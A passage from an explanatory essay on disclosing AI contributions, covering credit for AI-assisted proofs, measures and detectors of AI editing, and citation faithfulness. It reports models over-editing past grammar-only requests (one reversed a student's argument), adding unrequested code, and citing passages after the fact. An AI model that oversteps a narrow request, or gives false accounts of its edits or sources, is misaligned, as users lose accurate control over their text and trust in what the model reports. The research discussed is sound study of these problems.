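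The grades are still judgments, and here Feng and colleagues were grading their own system. They suggest that mathematicians should settle the details of the scale, and they propose "human-AI interaction cards" to make the process behind a result more transparent. They also published their prompts and the model's outputs, which outsiders can use to check the autonomy grade.

The same level number means different things on other scales. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), Level 4 is an AI that works for hours or days on an idea the researcher supplies, while in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) it is a system that forms its own hypotheses within a broad field. Readers can't interpret "Level 4" without knowing which scale it comes from.

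### Two contribution statements from November 2026

Most people who report AI contributions to research describe them in a few sentences rather than on a scale. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Earlier methods either used random choices or took very slightly longer than linear time, which is proportional to the network's size.

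In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes the three researchers as stating that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They credit themselves with checking the result carefully, then simplifying and clarifying it. This short graded disclosure is unusually clear because it names the model and its settings and separates ideas from verification and exposition. It doesn't cover who chose the problem, and "minimal" could mean anything from a single prompt to a week of encouraging prompts.

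Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gives a longer and more personal account of the Riemann hypothesis proof. Alpöge reports setting the direction by combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and finding the right setting in which to extend them. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge gives one specific example of Claude's contribution, the suggestion that a chain of operations called theta lifts should have length √X when the sum under study has length X. The proof also builds on an older argument by the mathematician Stepanov, and Alpöge's timeline of the work begins with a related result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

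Claude compiled that timeline. Alpöge warns that where Claude was the expert, the descriptions paraphrase an AI-written summary and might make no sense. In those parts, Alpöge relied on Claude's account of its own work to report who did what.

A reader can verify much more about the mathematics than about the credit. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second, independently written checker without errors. Rubinstein also listed the published results that the proof uses. But these checks can't show whether Alpöge or Claude first thought of using a particular theorem. Likewise, readers of the spanning-tree paper can check the algorithm but would need the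 conversations with the model to check who had the ideas.

Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is a record of that kind for an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function. It is a transcript of one Claude agent working for three and a half hours, with 54 messages from the model and 53 uses of tools. The agent started with an idea assigned by another Claude agent, found that it did not work, and then reached a result by a route that the assignment had not suggested. A reader can check each step of that sequence, but the transcript leaves out the model's reasoning text and covers only one agent within a larger session that a person was running.

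### A disputed origin

The origin of an idea can remain uncertain even when all sides publish detailed accounts. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds in finite time under a smooth outside force. About 12 hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had announced related results that he and Alpöge had found with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's.

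Buckmaster said that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Live Science quotes him as saying it was "a bright red flag" to hear that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because almost nobody else was taking that approach. He also said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a different history. The company began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two famous problems. It assigned groups of AI agents to every official version of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without an outside force, and a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof after 88 hours. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release, but says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products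 helped improve its models. In a firmer statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, the company said Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced the system.

The similarity between the methods doesn't settle the matter, because two teams that start from the same published work may well arrive at similar proofs without either copying the other. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's proof followed a method similar to the two mathematicians', although Bubeck said that its solution to a related problem was completely different. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Buckmaster credits those two with the central ideas. OpenAI's agents could read published work in a stored copy of the internet.

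OpenAI says the rumour prompted its attempt, so other people's progress influenced the decision to work on the problem even if it contributed nothing to the proof. Tracing the other influences would require the agents' 2.7 million messages and the model's training data, and even OpenAI's first statement left the effect of the training data open. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), researchers also worry about whether they can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished work.

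### The objection that everything is recombination

Some people would reject the question of what a model itself contributed. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so on this view everything it produces rearranges their work, and any credit belongs to them or to the user. The phrase "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models from 2021, expresses this view. Aaronson (2026) used the phrase ironically to mock the view in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

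One reply is that people recombine ideas too. Alpöge drew on Stepanov, and Buckmaster drew on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Very few mathematicians would have made a contribution if using earlier ideas ruled one out.

Combining known ideas can itself be an advance. When GPT-5.4 Pro solved Erdős problem 1196, Tao commented that the proof revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on the present state. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, Tao thought this could be a meaningful contribution well beyond the problem itself. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* describes a more modest combination, in which the Gemini model (2026) retrieved a known theorem from a distant field to get past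 an obstacle in computational geometry. Both cases join known parts, but a specialist would value the first more highly.

The objection is also partly testable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a model only on mathematics from before a certain date and comparing its discoveries with those people made later. If the model reached one of the later results, that exact result could not have come from its training data. A sceptic could still call it a rearrangement of older mathematics, but would then have to say the same of the human discovery.

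A narrower version of the objection still holds. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that a proof can settle a famous conjecture through a new concept or through a powerful extension of existing methods, and that mathematicians value proofs partly for the understanding they bring. A correct proof of an open problem is therefore a new result, but it may not contain a new idea. The objection is also right that a model can make a contribution and still rely on earlier work. A statement crediting the Navier–Stokes proof to 10,000 agents alone would leave out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

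For graded disclosure, though, a contribution only has to be new relative to what the user and the documents supplied. If the assistant had suggested that the council offer free transfers between the trial routes, the resident could truthfully report that the suggestion came from the assistant, even if many cities already offer them. The resident would have to search for earlier examples before calling the suggestion original.

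## Light edits and heavy rewrites

An edit is the difference between two versions of a text. When both versions exist, software can compute it exactly with a comparison called a diff. A word-level diff finds the longest series of words that appears in both versions in the same order. It marks all other words as deleted if they are in the old version and inserted if they are in the new one.

In the bus example, the resident wrote *The council should keep the scheme running after the trial ends*, and the assistant returned *The council should keep the service running once the trial ends*. The diff shows two replacements, "service" for "scheme" and "once" for "after". The edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one version into the other, which is 2 here. Dividing it by the length of the longer version (both have 11 words) gives 2/11, or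 18%.

A diff describes the wording exactly but can misrepresent what the editor did. If the assistant had moved the resident's original sentence to the top of the letter, a plain diff would show 11 deleted words and 11 inserted ones, even though the sentence had not changed. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revision, contrasts this kind of word matching with methods that pair passages by meaning.

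### Scope, intensity and magnitude

A count of changed words treats a swap of "once" for "after" the same as a swap of "weekend" for "weekday". Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, separate how many words an edit touched from how much it changed them. They use three quantities:

- Editing scope, Q, is the share of words in the new version that the edit affected.
- Editing intensity, M, is the average size of the change among the affected words, from 0 to 1.
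- Overall magnitude, S, is the product of the two: S = QM.

To calculate each word's intensity, software first matches the runs of words that are identical in both versions. In the gaps between these runs, it pairs old and new words by how similar they are in context, keeping the pairs in the same order in both versions. A replaced word gets an intensity of 1 minus its similarity to the old word. An inserted word gets an intensity of 1 because it has no partner.

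Suppose that "service" has a similarity of 0.9 to "scheme", and "once" has a similarity of 0.8 to "after". The intensities are then 0.1 and 0.2, which average 0.15. Since Q is 2/11, S is about 0.03.

The table applies the same arithmetic to three edits, each of which produces a letter of 100 words.

| Edit | Scope (Q) | Intensity (M) | Magnitude (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words replaced with near-synonyms | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
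| 5 words inserted | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| The word "not" inserted | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The 50 replacements and the five insertions have the same magnitude, but the resident would care about them for different reasons. Fifty near-synonyms could leave every claim intact and still make the letter sound like someone else's. The five inserted words could add the unsourced figure "about 40 hours a year". The inserted "not" has the smallest magnitude of all, yet it could turn the letter into a request that the council end the service.

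Deletions are an even bigger problem for this measure because it scores only the words in the new version. Deleting a "not" or a whole paragraph of counterarguments therefore has a magnitude of zero. The measure can also miss a reversal in meaning when a word is replaced with its opposite, because opposites such as "rose" and "fell" occur in similar contexts and may count as similar words.

Reporting Q and M separately would distinguish the 50 synonyms from the five insertions, but the resident could not tell from either number that the recommendation had been reversed. "5% edited by AI" gives only the amount of rewording, so the resident has to see the changed words to find out whether the meaning changed.

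### Detecting an edit without the original

The council official has only the finished letter and can't run a diff, so a detector has to look for wording that AI systems favour. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026), for example, "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" about 21 times.

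Older detectors label text only as "human" or "AI", which works poorly for edited text. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) built a test set called APT-Eval to measure the problem. They took 300 human texts of six kinds and had five models polish each one in 11 ways. Four instructions specified a degree of polishing, from "extremely minor" to "major", and seven specified a share of the words to change, from 1% to 75%. They discarded results whose meaning had changed too much, which left about 14,700 samples.

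Most of the 12 detectors tested could not distinguish light from heavy polishing. One classified 47.7% of lightly polished texts as AI-written, and 52.0% of heavily polished ones. Another flagged slightly fewer texts when an AI was asked to change 75% of the words than when it was asked to change 1%.

Some newer detectors add a class for AI-edited text. Li, Sheng and colleagues use four classes in *Beyond the Final Actor* to separate human writing polished by an AI from AI writing disguised as human. They point out that the two often have different consequences under institutions' rules.

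Classes still don't show how much a text was edited. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to estimate this as a score from 0 to 1. They had three commercial models edit human texts written before large language models were widely available, using 303 instructions such as "Make this more formal". Software measured the distance in meaning between each original and its edited version, and the detector learned to predict that distance from the edited version alone.

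EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with a macro-F1 of 0.904, while GPTZero, the next-best detector tested, scored 0.727. For each class, F1 combines the share of a detector's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages these scores across the classes, and a perfect detector scores 1. Three of the four researchers work at Pangram Labs, which sells AI detectors.

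When preparing the training data for EditLens, Thai and colleagues labelled texts with very small AI edits, such as an added comma, as human, and texts with very large ones as fully AI-generated. A text that EditLens classifies as human may therefore still contain small AI edits.

Bao and colleagues built MixDetect, a detector that works word by word. They aligned the before-and-after pairs from the EditLens data to label every word, then trained a model to predict, from the new version alone, whether an AI had edited each word and how heavily. Given a random edited word and a random unedited word, MixDetect scores the edited one higher 88.5% of the time (an AUROC of 0.885, where guessing gives 0.5).

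MixDetect is much worse at judging how much a replacement changed. Its estimates had a correlation of only 0.384 with the measured intensities, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. The average estimate was 0.587 for small replacements and 0.730 for large ones, which makes light edits hard to tell from heavy rewrites. Averaging over a whole text helps, with correlations of 0.878 for scope and 0.640 for intensity.

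A version of MixDetect that was also trained on fully AI-generated texts reached a macro-F1 of 0.916 on the three classes, compared with 0.881 for the smaller version of EditLens that Bao and colleagues tested. Its lead over the best published EditLens result is only about one point.

On APT-Eval, MixDetect's average magnitude rose from 0.085 for extremely minor polishing to 0.317 for major polishing. Most of the increase came from scope, so models asked for heavier polishing seem to change more words rather than change each word more. Magnitude had a correlation of 0.578 with the requested degree of polishing, which is higher than EditLens's 0.470 but too low to infer the degree reliably from a single text. Part of the error may come from models that did not follow the request.

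Bao and colleagues also tested nine editing commands from the writing assistant Grammarly. "Fix any mistakes" changed all three quantities only slightly. "Make it more detailed" was among the commands with the largest effect on scope, because it adds new material. "Paraphrase it" had a relatively large effect on intensity but not the largest effect on scope.

Another result suggests that MixDetect responds to AI wording and not just to any revision. The average magnitude stayed at about 0.011 when students revised their own essays, but it was 0.594 for AI-edited versions of the same essays.

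### False alarms and missed edits

A detector can make two errors that matter to the resident. It can report AI editing in a letter written without AI, or report that an AI wrote a letter when the AI only corrected the commas.

Saha and Feizi found the second error to be common in early 2025. Most detectors in their test wrongly flagged between 1% and 8% of untouched human texts. After a small, old model made extremely minor edits to such texts, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of them as AI-written, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%. An AI had been involved in the flagged texts, but people had written them. All three detectors may have changed since.

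Shan and colleagues ran a small version of EditLens on 273,420 texts that three open models had edited. They chose the cut-offs between classes that gave the best result on their test texts, so the figures below may somewhat overstate its performance.

| Edited texts | Classed as human | Classed as AI-edited | Classed as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.2% | 67.8% | 27.0% |
| Grammar corrections | 41.7% | 57.3% | 1.1% |
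| Edits for clarity | 2.9% | 59.6% | 37.5% |
| Up to 20% of words changed | 58.0% | 42.0% | 0.1% |

EditLens rarely classified lightly edited text as fully AI-generated, which is an improvement on older detectors. But it missed more than half of the edits that changed up to 20% of the words. Text that a person had asked an AI to make clearer also had a considerable chance of being classified as entirely AI-generated, though some of those texts may have changed so much that the label is debatable.

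The number of missed edits depends on how many false alarms an institution will accept. Shan and colleagues found that the same version of EditLens caught 76% of edited texts when they allowed it to flag 1% of human texts, and 91% when they allowed 5%. If 1,000 people submitted letters without using AI, the first setting would produce about 10 false alarms and the second about 50. Bao and colleagues give no false-positive rate for MixDetect.

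Edited text differs from generated text in kind as well as in degree. Shan and colleagues built a simple classifier from 14 style statistics, such as word variety and sentence length. It was better than EditLens at distinguishing edited from generated text (AUROC 0.98 against 0.85), but worse at distinguishing edited from human text (0.80 against 0.97). Combining the two gave 0.99 on the first task and 0.94 on the second.

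These results don't show how often the detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language. The human texts came from sources such as product reviews, news articles, Wikipedia and Reddit, and the studies did not separate them by the writer's first language. This is a serious gap because second-language writers have good reason to ask for grammar corrections.

Results for English may not carry over to other languages either. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that the commercial detector Originality.AI was 96% accurate on Arabic articles before any polishing. But it labeled 88% of the human-written articles as AI-written after Mistral and Gemma 3 had polished them.

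### Whether assistants keep to a light edit

Suppose the resident had asked the assistant only to correct the grammar. Researchers call this minimal-edit correction, in which the editor fixes clear errors and leaves the style alone. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains that language models tend to go further because their training favours fluent text. Standard tests of this task penalize a wrong correction more heavily than a missed error. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tries to limit these extra changes by adding a list of error types to the instruction to define what a model may correct.

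It is hard to get a light edit from a model with a short request. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three commercial models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. Some instructions asked for only the necessary corrections or only grammar fixes. Even with the minimal-edit instruction, the models' revisions had 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns than the drafts. When the students revised their own essays, the share of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%.

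In one example, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. A Claude Haiku model, asked to edit for grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, dropped "perhaps", and added that this would hold until the cars could be introduced efficiently. The edit reversed the student's reason, so the argument no longer makes sense.

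Over-editing may look worse in the study than it would be for the resident, for two reasons. The models had an expert's comments on each essay, and comments on claims or evidence could have led them to change more than grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured shifts in meaning with software whose results can depend on vocabulary as well as on the argument. But neither reason explains why a grammar edit would swap "perks" and "drawbacks".

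Longer texts give a model more chances to change a claim. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) reports a pilot in which 28 AI rewrites of whole scientific papers were checked for changed claims, and none passed. Some rewrites changed how cautious a claim was or how new the work was said to be, and others confused a paper's aims with its results. Checking that the numbers were unchanged was not enough to catch these errors.

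The researchers then worked one paragraph at a time and checked each edit automatically. One of them reviewed 79 of the resulting texts without seeing the results of the checks and judged all of them valid. In one of the experiments, only about 70% of the paragraph edits had passed the checks, so the good result depended on discarding many edits. The resident would be safer requesting corrections one paragraph at a time and reviewing each before accepting it.

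Over-editing is easier to measure in code, because researchers can introduce an error whose smallest repair they know. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small errors into each of 400 short programs and asked models to fix them. They measured the fraction of the program each model changed and subtracted the fraction that the smallest repair would change. If the smallest repair to a 100-token program changes one token and a model changes 20, the excess is 0.20 minus 0.01, or 0.19.

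One program needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly checks and processing that nobody had requested. Both the small repair and the large one passed all the tests, so a user could not have told them apart from the test results alone. In a blind review of 100 repairs with many excess edits, human reviewers found unnecessary changes in 82% of the cases they could decide. The rest were valid alternative repairs.

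Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced their average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting nearly halved its excess, while Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits even without the request. Over-editing therefore depends heavily on the model and the wording of the request. Training can reduce it further. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded a model for small, correct repairs, its excess fell to 0.050 on kinds of error it had not seen in training.

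### Damage over many edits

Errors can accumulate when someone repeatedly hands a document to an AI without checking it. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this with pairs of instructions that should cancel out. A model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference from it is an error the model introduced.

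They ran ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. The scores below measure how closely the result matched the original.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Average of these three | 95.1% | 75.2% |

Python code was the only field in which most of the 19 models kept at least 98% of the original. Giving four of the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered their scores by a further six points on average. The tools were basic, and better agent software or newer models may score higher. The tasks were major reorganizations, so the results don't predict how often a single grammar correction would damage a letter.

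Laban and colleagues calculated these percentages with a separate measure for each field, designed to respond to changes that matter there rather than to count changed words. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score sharply, while changing "200 g" to "0.2 kg" has no effect. General measures of similarity, including a judgment by GPT-5.4, agreed only moderately with these specialized ones. A measure for the resident's letter would similarly need to weight passenger figures, dates and the recommendation more heavily than ordinary wording.

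A diff can also be hard to use after a major reorganization. If an assistant splits a set of accounts into several files, a plain diff may mark almost every line as deleted from the old file and inserted in a new one, and one altered amount would be easy to miss.

### Summaries of changes

Assistants often describe their edits in a sentence such as "I corrected the grammar and kept your argument". That summary would have been false for the student whose "perks" became "drawbacks". No known study compares assistants' summaries with the actual diff, so it is unclear how often such summaries are false. The research on over-editing gives a reason to doubt them, but a model that edits too much could still describe its changes accurately.

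A fairly simple study could measure this. Researchers would ask a model to edit a text and summarize its changes, then check the summary against a diff. They could count the changes the summary left out and the reported changes that never happened. Changes of meaning would need a separate count, since a summary that reports 20 comma changes but omits one added or deleted "not" would be about 95% complete and still seriously misleading.

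People's own summaries of how they used AI are just as hard to check without the earlier version. *Making Revisions Understandable* includes a statement that its researchers used GPT-5.2 strictly for grammar correction and stylistic refinement. The statement is more informative than a yes-or-no label and may well be accurate, but a reader who has only the published paper can't verify it. A saved draft or a log made during writing would let readers check. The distinction between light edits and heavy rewrites may also matter legally, because European labelling rules have an exemption for standard editing.

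An application that has both versions can compute the diff, show every change in wording to the user, and ask the model to explain each one, rather than rely on the model's memory of what it changed. The model could still describe a change of meaning as a matter of style. For the resident's sentence, the application could truthfully report "two of 11 words replaced" and show both replacements, but the resident would still have to decide whether "service" means the same as "scheme".

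## Citations: supporting a claim versus being its source

Comparing drafts cannot show where the London sentence came from, because the resident never wrote a version of it. An assistant would usually use a citation for that. Suppose it returns *London began charging drivers to enter its centre in 2003* with a link to page 9 of the bus report. A reader could take the link to mean that page 9 confirms the date or that the assistant got the date from page 9.

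A source supports a sentence if someone who reads the source can confirm the sentence from it. An answer depends on a piece of information if the model would not have given that answer without it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation "correct" if the source supports the statement, and "faithful" if the source also had a causal effect on it. Support and dependence can each occur without the other:

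| How the London sentence and its citation came about | Support | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The model had not learned the date and read it on page 9 | Yes | Yes |
| The model recalled the date, then cited page 9 because it gives the same date | Yes | No |
| Page 9 mentions London's charge without a date, which prompted the model to bring it up and recall the year | No | Yes |
| The model recalled the date and cited a page about ticket prices | No | No |

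The resident would see the same sentence and the same link whether the model read the date on page 9 or recalled it and then found a page to cite. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization, where the model attaches a citation that played no part in producing the answer.

### How support became the standard

Most research on citations measures support. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, trace the standard to Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, who asked whether a statement is "attributable to identified sources". That test compares the statement with the source, without examining how the model produced the statement. Bernd Bohnet and colleagues automated the comparison with a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. In 2023 Tianyu Gao and colleagues introduced ALCE, a benchmark in which models answer questions from retrieved passages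 and cite them sentence by sentence. Its method of testing citations has since become the usual one.

Researchers commonly report two numbers. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that have a supporting citation. Suppose the assistant attaches five citations to the four factual sentences in the resident's letter:

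- The passenger figure and the sentence about former car users have one citation each, and both pages support them.
- The London sentence has two citations, one to page 9, which supports it, and one to page 2, which doesn't.
- The forty-hour figure has one citation, to a page that doesn't mention it.

Three of the five citations are good, so precision is 60%. Three of the four statements have a good citation, so recall is 75%. Deleting the two bad citations would raise precision to 100% and leave recall unchanged, because the forty-hour figure would still have no good citation. An assistant that cited only the passenger figure would have 100% precision but only 25% recall. The London sentence counts as a success in both measures even if page 9 had no effect on it.

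### How often cited pages fail to support the text

According to Abbas and colleagues, a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences from AI search engines. The results of recent audits vary widely, partly because they count different things.

The largest study covers Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. A language model split these into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with all the pages its Overview cited. It judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. For 7.0% no cited page mentioned the claim, for 2.7% a cited page contradicted it, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. One Overview said Artemis II would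 orbit the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

The true rate may be lower, because the software did not read social media or video pages, and some weather pages had changed by the time it read them. If the social media and video pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The language model's judgments seem reliable, since people agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked. The credibility of the cited sites had almost no correlation with whether the claims matched them.

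A second audit of the same product found three times as many unsupported claims. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis that Oumi, which sells tools for building AI models, did for The New York Times. Oumi ran 1,609 difficult factual questions and found support for only 67% of 4,876 claims. About 91% of the Overviews gave the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported.

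The questions were harder than typical searches, which may explain part of the gap. Oumi also checked claims only against the passages that Google's links highlight, while Xu and colleagues checked them against the full text of each page. A claim confirmed two paragraphs below the highlighted passage would fail Oumi's test but pass theirs.

Oumi also compared an older and a newer version of the Overviews on 158 questions. The share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The newer version would show this pattern if it relied more on the model's memory, but also if it added more background detail. Oumi did not test where the answers came from.

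Research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report, have similar problems. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems and measured what share of their citations supported the text. In August 2025 the figure was 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 72% for You.com's and 58% for Perplexity's, but only 31% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search. A language model judged whether the citations supported the text, and its judgments correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62), so small differences between products mean little.

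*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two other benchmarks of research agents. On one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On the other, built from 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

Audits disagree partly because they count partial support differently. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real papers that three models gave when answering biomedical research questions. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. Precision is therefore 37% if only full support counts and 84% if partial support counts too. A second judging model found no support in 10.6% of cases.

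### The planting probe

An audit of support cannot detect post-rationalization when the cited page happens to agree with the answer. Wallat and colleagues therefore devised a test that tries to move the citation without changing the evidence:

1. A model answers a question from several retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement in the answer and add them to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
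3. They ask the same question again, with the altered passage in place, and see whether the citation moves to it.

The original evidence stays in the context, and the planted words are too few to add new evidence. If a citation recorded where the answer came from, it should still point to the same source.

Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents. When the original statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for it 12% of the time if the passage came from a random document. The figure was 57% if the model had judged the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% if it had cited the passage for something else.

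These raw rates may overstate the effect of the planted words, because the model might have cited some of the altered passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a control in which the model answers from the same passages without the planted words. Subtracting the control rate isolates the effect of the planting. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters, gave it five passages per question, and required exactly one citation at the end of each sentence.

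In one case, Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon episode unrelated to Ledger or the film. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still there.

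In the researchers' main test, which plants the words in a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, the control rate has to be zero. Removing the words restores the original passages, and the researchers had set the model to always choose the most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer and citations. They confirmed this by comparing the contexts.

The control mattered more when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. On one dataset, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its new answer in 58 of 69 cases, but it cited that passage in all 69 without the planted words, so the 58 cases don't show widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the matching statement, 9 of the 69 had moved, while none had in the control.

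Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents built from the same 7-billion-parameter model and trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for final answers that a program could check. The table gives the share of citations that moved in the main test.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
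| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

On two of the datasets, about one citation in seven followed the planted words. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, so a rate measured on one collection of documents does not describe a model in general. RAGTruth has web text and longer answers, but the study does not show which of these explains the lower rate.

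Training for correct answers did not detectably improve the citations. Search-R1 and ReSearch were sometimes above the original model and sometimes below it, by amounts that could be chance. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the difference of 3 percentage points on RAGTruth was statistically clear. The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so a smaller improvement is possible. Khan and Bhuyan also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so the result might differ in normal use. Still, the lack of a detectable improvement is hardly surprising, since training did not penalize wrong citations.

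A citation that moves shows that shared wording can determine what a model cites, even when the passage contains no evidence. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read Ledger's name in passage 1 and then chosen a citation by matching words. A citation that stays in place also doesn't show that the answer depended on the cited passage, because a model can recall a fact from memory and still cite the best passage for it every time.

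Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage could instead count as obedience, since the passage does contain the planted words and the model was instructed to answer only from the passages. This seems a poor explanation of the Ledger case, where the planted words are an unfinished phrase in a cartoon summary. It would be more plausible if the four words stated a complete fact. Khan and Bhuyan have not checked by hand how often each interpretation applies.

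The models tested are also a poor guide to today's assistants, because those in the replication have 7 billion parameters and Command R+, though much larger, dates from 2024. Outsiders could run the probe on many current products, since they would only need to control the documents and see the citations.

### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it add a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. The model tended to add a citation after its answer when the document was relevant and to end the sentence there when it was not.

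They then copied small parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether its preference for citing changed. Parts that made a large difference must contribute to the decision.

The process seems to begin with matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the model then links it to "Uganda" in the question. Replacing the activity at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question is the same in both runs. Later layers combine this signal with others just before the model either opens a citation bracket or ends the sentence. The activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

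Van Dort and Heuss also found that amplifying the relevant components by 20% made the model add more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with a negligible effect on the accuracy of its answers. If citing were simply a by-product of reading the answer in the document, it would be harder to change the model's citations without also changing its answers.

A name-matching rule could explain why the Ledger citation moved, since the altered passage contained both the Joker and the actor's name, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different models. Van Dort and Heuss studied one model, mostly with one document at a time, and did not trace how it produces its answers, so they cannot rule out that answering and citing share some of the same mechanisms. A matching name is a reasonable sign that a document is relevant, but it isn't evidence that the model used the document.

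### Measuring dependence directly

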